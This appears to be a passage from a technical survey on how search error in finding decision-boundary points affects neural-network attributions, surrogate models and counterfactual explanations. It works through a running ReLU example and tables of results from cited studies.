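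In the example, the gradient jumps by 4 at the line x2 = 1, which is 1 unit from the input, so λ must be 4. The bound is 4 × 1.70 = 6.8, and the true difference between the gradients is 4. The bound holds, but the normal is only 4.12 long, so an error of 6.8 would let the saliency map point in any direction. The bound limits the direction only if λD is smaller than ‖n‖. The angle between the saliency map and the normal is then at most arcsin(λD/‖n‖), so keeping it below 30° requires λD < ‖n‖/2.

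A short distance to the boundary does not guarantee this in a ReLU network. The input (2.9, 0.99) is 0.034 from the boundary, but it is also 0.01 below the line where the gradient jumps. At this input, λ is 400 and the bound is about 14.

The same assumption also limits the effect of search error. Suppose an attack returns a boundary point p at distance U, again within δ. The gradient at p differs from the gradient at x by at most λU, and the gradient at x′ differs from it by at most λD, so

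‖∇f(p) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ λ(U + D) ≤ 2λU.

This bound also covers points on the wrong piece. In the example it allows an error of 18.8, far more than the actual 4. Where λ is small enough for the bound to be useful, any nearby boundary point gives much the same attribution, but so does the input itself. A search is therefore worth running only on networks where its errors can noticeably change the attribution.

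### Smoothing as a cheaper substitute

The attribution method SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. This average equals the gradient of a smoothed network, whose scores are the original network's scores averaged over the same noise. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes 100 queries, compared with up to 2,000 for the boundary search. The preprint recommends it when finding the boundary takes too much computation.

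The argument for this is Theorem 1 of the preprint, which concerns a one-layer ReLU network smoothed with noise of standard deviation σ. According to the theorem, the gradients at the input and at the closest boundary point differ by an amount that shrinks like 1/σ. The proof first shows that the difference is at most βCD, where β falls as the noise grows, C depends on the weights and on the smallest gradient nearby, and D is the distance to the closest boundary point. It then replaces D with R, the radius within which the smoothed network's prediction is certain not to change.

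But R is a lower bound on D, and this step needs an upper bound. If βC = 1, D = 2 and R = 0.5, the gradients could differ by as much as 2, but the theorem would give a bound of 0.5. The distance U found by an attack is an upper bound on D, so it would work instead.

The preprint also incorrectly takes β to be proportional to 1/σ². The noise distribution in the proof has standard deviation π/(√3·β), which makes β proportional to 1/σ. Because R grows in proportion to σ when the class probabilities are fixed, the product βR would then stay constant. With both corrections, the bound becomes proportional to U/σ.

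The version that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 has a new theorem and proof. For a class score max(0, w·x), the gradient after smoothing is

Φ(w·x / s)·w, with s = σ‖w‖,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difference between the gradients at two points is then at most ‖w‖·erf(‖w‖(‖x‖ + r) / (√2·s)), where r is the distance between the points and erf is the error function. This bound decreases as σ grows, and the faulty step is gone.

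The new result is still weaker than it looks because it treats r as fixed, although smoothing moves the boundary and so changes the distance to it. More importantly, both gradients are multiples of w, so they point in the same direction for every σ, and the theorem only concerns their lengths. The normal between two classes is the difference of two such gradients, and neither proof shows that the saliency map becomes better aligned with this normal.

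The running example does behave as Wang and colleagues expect. Averaging f over Gaussian noise gives the following results for the input (0, 0):

| σ | Distance to the smoothed boundary | Angle between the saliency map and that boundary's normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 1.70 | 76° |
| 1 | 1.48 | 36° |
| 2 | 0.79 | 9° |

At σ = 2 the saliency map is (−1, −1.23), which correctly ranks x2 first. But the smoothed classifier's boundary, which the map matches closely, is less than half as far away as the original boundary. The map is still 25° off the original normal, (1, 4). SmoothGrad explains the smoothed classifier, and how well that explanation applies to the original classifier depends on σ.

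The evidence for deep networks is a test on 500 ImageNet images, in which the l2 difference between the gradients at the input and at the boundary point fell as σ rose from 0.15 to 0.35. This result is hard to interpret because the l2 difference also falls if smoothing merely shortens the gradients. The attack also continued until fewer than 10% of the noisy copies kept their original class, which normally puts the final point well beyond the smoothed boundary.

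### Robust training as a substitute

Training a network on adversarial examples also brings the saliency map closer to the normal. Wang and colleagues measured the l2 difference between the saliency map and BSM. In their conference slides, they also reported the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle), which doesn't depend on the length of the gradients.

| Dataset | l2 difference, standard | l2 difference, robust | Cosine distance, standard | Cosine distance, robust |
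|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.96 | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | 8.48 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

On ImageNet, the l2 difference is about 20 times smaller for the robust network, but the angle implied by the cosine distance falls only from about 44° to 30°, so most of the reduction in the l2 difference comes from shorter gradients. On CIFAR-10 the angle falls much further, from about 56° to 18°. The boundary is farther from the input in robust networks, so a shorter path can't explain the better alignment.

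The l2 difference also depends on the type of adversarial training. Two ImageNet networks trained against l-infinity attacks had differences of 2.25 and 1.61, several times the 0.41 of the network trained against l2 attacks.

Walker and colleagues describe an extreme case where the gradient of every logit at a training example is a multiple of the example itself. They prove that, under certain limits on its weights, such a classifier is as robust as possible on its training data. The difference between two logits then has a gradient in the same direction, so using a single logit does not distort the ranking. But the saliency map is a scaled copy of the input, so it would look sharp and sensible to a viewer without picking out any part of the image as decisive.

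Robust training is a substitute only when the user is free to choose the network. If the network to be explained is already in use, a robust replacement may make its decisions for different reasons.

### Attributions along the attack's path

Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which Pan, Li and Zhu proposed in 2021, uses the whole path of the attack. It runs a targeted PGD attack towards each of several other classes. At every step, it multiplies the gradient by the step taken, and it adds up these products until the model predicts the target class. Wang and colleagues used 15 targets and at most 15 steps per target for ImageNet.

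AGI has no separate search to improve. In the example, its path runs from (0, 0) along x1, so it gives (3, 0), the same as BIG with the wrong boundary point. Its result depends on the path as well as the end point, so a different step size can change the explanation even if the attack ends at the same point.

Wang and colleagues show how the path affects attributions using the function min(x, y), going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A path that raises x first and then y gives all the credit to y, and the reverse order gives it all to x. The function treats its two inputs identically, and the straight path gives each 0.5. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, because f is a sum of separate functions of x1 and x2, so every path to the same point gives the same scores.

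In *AttEXplore*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) add that a targeted attack may cross the boundaries of several other classes before it reaches its target. AGI then collects gradients from well beyond the closest boundary, a form of overshoot. They also question the aim of finding the closest point, because training data generally lie far from the boundary. The boundary may therefore be inaccurate, and inputs near it tend to be unlike the training data.

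AttEXplore introduces a method of the same name, which searches for changes that would carry the input across the decision boundaries of many different models. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the image, adds noise, randomly rescales their spatial frequencies and averages the gradients of the copies. It multiplies this average by the change made to the image in that step and adds up the products, as AGI does. By design, the result reflects more than the network being explained, which may make it more stable but also makes it a weaker guide to why that network made its decision.

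Other methods vary the search or the baseline. *ABE* (2025) describes MFABA, which computes boundary points more efficiently but relies on a basic iterative attack that limits how much of the boundary it explores. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) uses an adversarial example as the baseline for IG and argues that this removes the ambiguity of choosing a baseline. However, the baseline then depends on the choice of attack, since different attacks return different adversarial examples. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), which is not a boundary-based method, averages over many baselines on the line between a reference point and the input, because a single fixed path can accumulate noise. Applying this to BIG would not correct a wrong boundary point, because all the baselines would lie on the line between that point and the input.

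### Localisation tests

Wang and colleagues compared eight attributions on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images with a box drawn around the object. They used a standard ResNet50 and a robust one trained against l2 attacks of size 3.0. Four scores measure how well an attribution matches the box, and higher is better for all of them:

- Localisation is the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores, divided by the area that either of them covers.
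- Energy is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- Positive share is the proportion of the attribution inside the box that is positive, by absolute size.
- Concentration is higher when the large scores inside the box lie close together.

Each cell gives the average for the standard network, then for the robust one.

| Attribution | Localisation | Energy | Positive share | Concentration |
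|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 4.35 / 5.03 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.88 / 4.12 |
| AGI | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 4.01 / 4.32 |
| Saliency map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.92 / 4.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 3.94 / 4.23 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 4.25 |
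| IG, black baseline | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 4.37 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 3.93 / 4.34 |

BIG has or ties for the best score in every column except energy on the standard network, where SmoothGrad is slightly better. BSM does no better than the ordinary saliency map on the standard network and hardly any better on the robust one. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of the boundary is not enough. Search error could also explain this result, because BSM depends entirely on the gradient at one point, and for more than a quarter of the images that point may not have been on the boundary.

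Part of BIG's lead comes from its construction. At the closest l2 boundary point, x − x′ equals the margin's gradient times a non-negative factor. If the line from x′ to x lies in one linear region, each BIG score for the margin is that factor times the square of the feature's gradient, so no score can be negative. This guarantees a positive share near 1, wherever the object is. Extra positive pixels also raise the localisation score. With a box that covers half the image, a map with randomly placed signs scores 0.33 if half of its pixels are positive and 0.39 if 65% are. Energy is less sensitive to signs, but squaring gives more weight to the largest gradients. Comparing BIG with a squared BSM would show how much the path contributes.

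Another score counts the images on which the highlighted area and the box overlap by more than half. SmoothGrad scored higher than BIG on the standard network and lower on the robust one. Wang and colleagues argue that SmoothGrad is faithful to the smoothed classifier but less faithful to the original.

On the robust network, IG's energy is 0.65 and BIG's is 0.74, and the gap in positive share is larger. The table therefore does not support the preprint's conclusion that IG gives "effectively identical explanations" with less computation once a network is robust.

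The boxes are also an imperfect standard. The preprint notes that many miss relevant objects or are too large. And if a network relies on the background, a faithful attribution should score badly.

### A different test, a different ranking

Zhu and colleagues used a test that doesn't need boxes. The insertion score adds pixels to an image in order of importance and measures how the network's output responds, and higher is better. The averages are for 1,000 ImageNet images:

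| Attribution | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttEXplore | 0.473 | 0.420 | 0.319 |
| AGI | 0.424 | 0.380 | 0.259 |
| Saliency map | 0.397 | 0.256 | 0.209 |
| BIG | 0.356 | 0.227 | 0.176 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.301 | 0.236 | 0.142 |
| IG | 0.227 | 0.114 | 0.070 |

Here BIG does worse than the plain saliency map on all three networks, and AGI does much better than both. BIG does slightly better than both on the deletion score, which removes pixels instead, but Zhu and colleagues consider that score less reliable.

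A weak search may have contributed to BIG's low scores. BIG processed 3.4 images per second and IG 19.7, so BIG was about six times slower. The full search of Wang and colleagues takes up to 2,000 queries, compared with 40 for the integration, which should make BIG about fifty times slower. Zhu and colleagues may have run a much shorter search, although batching could also have reduced the difference in speed.

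### Whether search quality has been tested alone

Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they reran BIG with PGD as the only attack. On the standard ImageNet network, all four scores stayed the same, as expected, because the other attacks had barely reduced the average distance there.

On the robust network, the full search found points that were 9% closer on average, yet PGD alone scored slightly higher, with 0.76 against 0.74 for energy, 0.96 against 0.92 for positive share and 5.10 against 5.03 for concentration. Wang and colleagues suggest that PGD approximates the closest boundary better on robust networks. But if the PGD runs were the same, the full search can't have found a more distant point than PGD alone, because it includes those runs and keeps the closest point. A likelier explanation is that the box scores don't improve when the point is closer.

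The search reduced the average distance most on the standard CIFAR-10 network, by 71%. The comparison doesn't include CIFAR-10 because that dataset has no boxes.

Zhu and colleagues varied the attack in their method, AttEXplore. The insertion score on Inception-v3 stayed between 0.462 and 0.467 as the number of steps increased from 5 to 30, and a sixfold increase in perturbation size raised it from 0.464 to 0.473. AttEXplore doesn't look for the closest boundary point, so we can infer little about BSM or BIG from these results.

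None of these experiments measures how much the attribution for a given image changes when the search improves. Measuring this would require comparing the attribution maps directly, ideally on networks small enough for an exact solver to find the true closest boundary point.

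## How search error changes surrogate models and counterfactuals

A surrogate model can depend on hundreds of attack results, while a counterfactual is a single result that a person may act on. For both, as with attributions, a point on the wrong piece of the boundary does more harm than one slightly too far away. The usual test of a surrogate's quality does not detect when a point is on the wrong piece, and in the running example the wrong piece even gets a better score.

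### How ABLE builds a surrogate

LIME, the best-known surrogate method, samples random points around the input and fits a linear model to the network's probabilities, giving nearby points more weight. If the input is far from the boundary, all of these points may belong to one class. ABLE, which Khadka and colleagues will present at the KDD 2026 conference, uses attacks to obtain points on both sides:

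1. Sample 150 neighbours by adding random noise to the input, with an l2 length of at most 0.2.
2. Attack each neighbour until its predicted class changes.
3. Attack the resulting point until the prediction returns to the neighbour's class.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 300 points from steps 2 and 3, using the network's predictions as labels.

Logistic regression fits a flat boundary between the two classes, and the coefficients of the boundary's normal vector are the feature scores. If there are more than two classes, the attack in step 3 targets the original class, because an untargeted attack might end in a third class.

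Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six tabular datasets with 6 to 54 features, on subjects such as credit default, income and breast cancer. On each dataset they trained a plain network with two hidden layers (MLP) and two attention-based networks, TabNet and TabTransformer. For each of the 18 models, they explained 100 inputs and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

Fidelity here is R², computed on new points near the input. It is 1 if the surrogate's probabilities match the network's exactly, 0 if the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average probability, and negative if it does worse. ABLE had the highest fidelity on 16 of the 18 models, all but the TabNet models for income and for car evaluation.

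The figure of 16 uses the best of four ABLE variants for each model, but a user would have to choose one in advance. PGD alone beat all four baselines on 15 models. The baselines were also scored on points from their own neighbourhoods, so the methods were not compared on the same points.

### The same surrogate with four attacks

The four variants differ only in the attack. ETDeepFool is a modified DeepFool, and HopSkipJump is a black-box boundary attack. Among the baselines, GLIME had the best average stability and CALIME had the best average fidelity. Both are variants of LIME. To measure stability, the five most important features are listed before and after a small change to the input, and the number of features on both lists is divided by the number on at least one.

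| Method | Fidelity (R²) | Models on which it beat every baseline | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, PGD | 0.906 | 15 | 0.915 | 2.66 |
| ABLE, ETDeepFool | 0.898 | 14 | 0.928 | 0.82 |
| ABLE, FGSM | 0.880 | 13 | 0.932 | 0.25 |
| ABLE, HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 12 | 0.901 | 2.90 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | – | 0.903 | 0.19 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | – | 0.435 | 56.5 |

PGD takes about ten times as long as FGSM and its fidelity is 0.026 higher, while FGSM has the highest stability. Fidelity depends more on the network than on the attack. With PGD, it averages 0.97 for the MLPs and 0.83 for TabNet. The ranking of the attacks also changes from model to model. On the TabTransformer for car evaluation, HopSkipJump scored 0.926, PGD 0.826 and FGSM 0.657.

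Khadka and colleagues count 300 queries for the FGSM variant, one per attack. Each attack takes at least three passes, counting forward and backward passes separately, so the total is at least 900. This is still well below the 5,000 samples LIME typically uses.

The stability scores are less informative than they look, mainly because a search that makes the same mistake every time still gets a perfect score. The car dataset also has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four, and its score cannot fall below 0.67.

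### Why high fidelity can hide the wrong piece

The experiment's results do not include the distances from the input to the pairs, so we cannot tell which attack came closest to the nearest piece of the boundary. Fidelity is a poor substitute for these distances, as the running example shows.

The classifier is f(x1, x2) = 3 − x1 − 4·max(0, x2 − 1), and the input is (0, 0). All neighbours within 0.2 of the input have x2 below 1, so every gradient-based attack increases only x1. All 150 pairs therefore straddle the vertical piece of the decision boundary, x1 = 3, and the surrogate gives x2 no importance. The closest boundary point, (0.41, 1.65), is on the slanted piece, where x2 has four times the weight of x1.

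Near the input, however, f is exactly 3 − x1, so a surrogate based on the vertical piece can match the network's probabilities and reach an R² of 1. A surrogate with the correct slanted boundary, 7 − x1 − 4·x2 = 0, would vary mainly with x2, which has no effect on f near the input. Even with the best possible scaling, its R² would be about −2.3. The surrogate that best describes the network around the input scores higher on this test, but it may not be the one that describes the nearest boundary. HopSkipJump's lower fidelity therefore doesn't prove that its search was worse.

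Comparing predicted classes instead of probabilities does not solve the problem. Within 0.2 of the input, the network and both surrogates predict A everywhere. Even in a disc of radius 2, which contains part of the slanted piece, the surrogate with the vertical boundary matches the network over 96.6% of the area.

Choosing ABLE's settings by fidelity could make the problem worse. With 150 neighbours, average fidelity fell from 0.908 at radius 0.2 to 0.890 at radius 1, so Khadka and colleagues chose 0.2. That radius also gives the attacks the least varied starting points. In the example, a gradient-based attack would reach the slanted piece only if it started from a neighbour more than 1 away from the input.

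### A single boundary point in a learned space

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that fits its surrogate around one boundary point. The method starts with the training examples of the other class that are closest to the input. It uses bisection to find a boundary point on the line from the input to each example, and keeps the one closest to the input. It then samples points around that boundary point, labels them with the classifier and fits a logistic regression.

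For images, the search runs in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. Distances between these lists are meant to reflect visible differences better than distances between pixels. The surrogate's features are attributes that a user has labelled, such as "smiling" or "blurry".

This search needs no gradients from the classifier, so a switched-off unit cannot misdirect it. In the running example, bisecting from the training point (0, 3) leads to (0, 1.75), on the slanted piece. A fit to a small sample around that point gives the correct normal, (1, 4). The search would fail if all the nearby training points, like (4, 0), led to the vertical piece.

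Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested the method on artificial flower images whose true class boundary consists of two planes, defined by properties such as petal length. The surrogates agreed with the classifier on 97.0% of the points sampled around the boundary point. Their coefficients had an average cosine similarity of 0.858 with those of the closest plane and 0.925 with those of whichever plane matched better, so some surrogates described the farther plane. This can be correct, because crossing the closest plane does not always change the class. But the 97.0% agreement cannot be used to distinguish these cases from search errors, because the points were sampled around whichever boundary point the search found.

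A test on photographs of celebrities also shows that a surrogate with low fidelity can still lead to a nearby boundary point. A version of LIME that used the same attributes explained only 32.7% of the variation in the network's probabilities, but moving in the direction it gave reached the boundary at a latent distance of 2.1, almost the same as the 2.0 for the boundary-based method.

With 1,000 training examples and 20 bisection steps each, the search takes 20,000 forward passes through the classifier and another 20,000 through the autoencoder's decoder. The autoencoder changed the predicted class of about one image in ten, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues left these images out of their tests.

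### One wrong point and many scattered pairs

If the single boundary point is on the wrong piece of the decision boundary, the surrogate still describes that piece accurately. Its coefficients are internally consistent and it agrees closely with the classifier around that point, so one can notice the error only by finding a closer boundary point.

Using many pairs can also fail when they land on several pieces of the boundary. Suppose class B also covered everything to the right of x1 = 1.6 in the example. Half of the pairs might then straddle the boundary at (1.6, 0), with normal (1, 0), and the other half at (0.41, 1.65), with normal (1, 4). A line that separates every pair must pass close to both points, so its normal is about (1, 0.72), which matches neither piece. The point on the line closest to the input is (1.05, 0.76), which is well inside class A.

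Vlassopoulos and colleagues describe the same problem in LIME, which averages the pieces of the boundary within its sampling radius. Scattered pairs are easier to diagnose than a single wrong point, because their distances and directions from the input fall into separate groups. A user could fit one surrogate per group and report the one closest to the input. If all the attacks have the same error, as they do from (0, 0), the pairs form a single group, which doesn't reveal the error.

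### What an overestimated distance does to a counterfactual

Suppose class A means a refused loan and the applicant is at (0, 0). A counterfactual at (3, 0) corresponds to raising x1 by 3, but raising x2 by 1.75 would be enough. The explanation overstates the necessary change and omits the feature that matters most.

Bisection would remove any overshoot, but the user would still get advice about the wrong feature. Small errors also matter more in a counterfactual than in an attribution, because the user receives the point itself, including any error in it.

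Exact solvers can avoid such errors on small networks. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) used mixed-integer programming on networks with two hidden layers of ten units. For 500 people from each of three datasets about income, reoffending and credit, this exact method found closer counterfactuals in less time than DiCE, a gradient-based method. DiCE found no counterfactual for two people in the income dataset.

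Mohammadi and colleagues ran DiCE with its default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. DiCE scaled better than the exact method to larger networks, although its distances were still much larger. On these networks, numerical instability sometimes caused the exact method to fail or return larger distances, so its guarantee did not always hold in practice.

Another option is to report the remaining uncertainty. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) uses a logical solver to bisect the distance and returns both a counterfactual and a lower bound on the smallest possible distance, so an applicant could see how much smaller the required change might be. But this approach is limited to very small models. Mohammadi and colleagues note that the solver may never finish even for a network with 20 units.

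### Flip points as explanations

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use the closest boundary point, which they call the closest flip point, as an explanation in its own right. Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, turns it into a written report. For one person whom a network rated a bad credit risk, the smallest change involved five features:

| Feature | Current value | Flip point, fractions allowed | Flip point, whole numbers where required |
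|---|---|---|---|
| Average months in file | 84 | 105.6 | 111.2 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 20 | 24.1 | 24 |
| Months since last delinquency | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in the last 12 months | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Revolving balance (% of limit) | 33 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

Requiring whole numbers for some features changed the target for the revolving balance from 19.4 to 8.5. Rounding the result of an ordinary attack would not have given the second value, because rounding leaves the other features unchanged when they need to compensate. The search must therefore include such requirements from the start.

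The report also lists changes that would not help. No single feature could flip this prediction, and only 29 of the 190 pairs of features could. A fine search along a line is fairly good evidence that one feature cannot flip a prediction, but a failed search over a larger group is weak evidence, and only a verifier could prove that no combination works.

Search error matters most when a flip point suggests discrimination. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* describes a person with a predicted income above $50,000 whose flip point differs in race, type of employer and marital status. The paper acknowledges that its search may not find the closest point. If a slightly closer flip point left race unchanged, an explanation based on it would not mention race. Repeating the search with race held fixed would show how much the distance to the flip point depends on race.

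Yousefzadeh ran a related test on a 25-year-old Black man with a predicted income of at most $50,000. He changed the man's race to Asian and searched again. The age at the flip point fell only from 30.3 to 29.9, which a small search error could explain. With education also held fixed, the age fell from 41.9 to 32.4, and the required working hours fell too. This is stronger evidence that race affects the prediction, but it still depends on the two searches being about equally accurate.

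Other uses, such as identifying the likely alternative class, tolerate more error. A network classified one image of an 8 as a 3 with 98% confidence. The boundary with class 8 was 0.16 away and the next closest, with class 5, was 0.56 away, so the search correctly identified 8 as the likely alternative with plenty of room for error. Ranking class 5 against class 2, whose boundary was 0.58 away, would require distances accurate to within about 4%.

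### Restarts and retrained models

Two runs from different random points could give the same applicant different advice, such as changing x1 by 3 in one run and changing mainly x2 in the other. Fixing the random seed makes the answer repeatable but not more accurate. A better approach is to keep the closest result of many runs and present clearly different alternatives with their distances. Mohammadi and colleagues generate such alternatives by requiring each new counterfactual to be a minimum distance from the earlier ones.

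Even an exact counterfactual can fail when the network is retrained. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) retrained networks with a different random seed or with one training example changed. Up to 94% of counterfactuals no longer received the desired prediction.

Even a small change to the model can reverse the decision at a point on the boundary. If retraining changed the constant in the example from 3 to 3.1, f would be 0.1 at (0.41, 1.65) and the applicant would be refused again. The same would happen at (3, 0), although it is much farther from the input. Extra distance caused by a search error therefore doesn't protect a counterfactual against retraining.

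Moving a counterfactual past the boundary on purpose helps, but moving it too far can bring it close to another boundary. Suppose class B in the example were a band between the lines x1 + 4·x2 = 7 and x1 + 4·x2 = 9. Along the perpendicular from the input, the band would begin at distance 1.70 and end at 2.18. The safest point would be the middle, at 1.94. A counterfactual at 2.10 would be farther from the input than the middle but closer to a boundary. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen in networks with a single hidden layer. In all but one case in their experiments, a counterfactual's distance from the input explained only about 5% of the variation in how often it failed.

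They propose looking for points where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. Their theoretical support covers only retraining that changes the last layer alone. A counterfactual chosen this way is no longer the closest one, so an explanation should give two distances, one for the smallest change that works now and one for the larger change that is more likely to keep working after retraining.

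### When the closest point is unrealistic

The closest boundary point may describe a person who could not exist. In one of Yousefzadeh's reports, a network predicted that a woman with a current bill of $3,913 would default. If only the bill changed, it would have to fall to −$2,310,000 to flip the prediction.

This counterfactual is useless as advice, but it describes the network correctly and reveals a flaw. Someone who owes nothing cannot default, so a bill of zero should have been enough for the network to predict no default. Yousefzadeh found that the training data contained no such examples, and the network had not learned the rule. Good accuracy on the test data had not revealed the problem, and restricting the search to realistic inputs would also have hidden it.

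This reply is convincing for someone auditing a network, but not for an applicant who needs to know what to do. An applicant needs a search with constraints, such as requiring that age not decrease or that exactly one marital status be selected. Mohammadi and colleagues build such constraints into their exact search. Constraints change which point is closest, so the unconstrained distance to the boundary is a poor measure of how well a constrained search has done.

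ABLE's attack pairs have a similar problem. Khadka and colleagues encode categories as numbers and attack them as if they were continuous, so a pair may straddle the boundary at a value between two categories. The surrogate can still describe the network there, but no real input has that value.

### Explanations from verified bounds

Verified bounds cover every input within a given radius and so avoid the search altogether. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don’t Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, use them to score features with a method called EVA. It starts from the largest lead that any other class can gain over the predicted class c within a ball B around the input:

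AO(B) = max over d in B and l ≠ c of f_l(x + d) − f_c(x + d).

A negative value means the predicted class cannot change. EVA computes an upper bound on AO(B), then a second bound with a group of features u held fixed, and subtracts the second from the first. A large difference means the features in u contribute a lot to changing the class.

In the running example, suppose each feature can change by up to 2. Class B's largest lead is then 3, at (2, 2). It falls to 1 with x1 fixed at 0 and to −1 with x2 fixed at 0. These drops give scores of 2 for x1 and 4 for x2, which rank the features correctly. A gradient-based search from (0, 0) would stop at (2, 0) and give x2 a score of zero. With a radius of 1, even the exact score for x2 is zero, because the ReLU unit never switches on.

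Fel and colleagues divided images into a 12 × 12 grid and scored each cell. The table compares the running times with those of Greedy-AS, which can require more than 50,000 attacks per explanation.

| Dataset | Explanations | EVA | Greedy-AS | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 1.29 s | 335 s | 0.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 12.7 s | 4,618 s | 0.16 s |
| ImageNet | 100 | 6,454 s | 180,056 s | 0.36 s |

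On MNIST and CIFAR-10, EVA is hundreds of times faster than Greedy-AS. On ImageNet, it takes about 65 seconds per image, even though it no longer gives a guarantee. Verifying the full ImageNet network was impractical, so Fel and colleagues estimated the range of values in its second-to-last layer from random samples and used verified bounds only for the rest. Random samples can miss the extremes of that range, just as an attack can.

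Loose bounds also cause errors. On MNIST, the tightest combination of bounds scored 0.736 on the insertion test (higher is better), compared with 0.588 for the simplest bounds. Even with full verification, the guarantee does not extend to the feature scores. Each score is the difference between two upper bounds, so it can be too high or too low if one bound is looser than the other. EVA also does not return a changed input, so it can replace an attribution but not a counterfactual.
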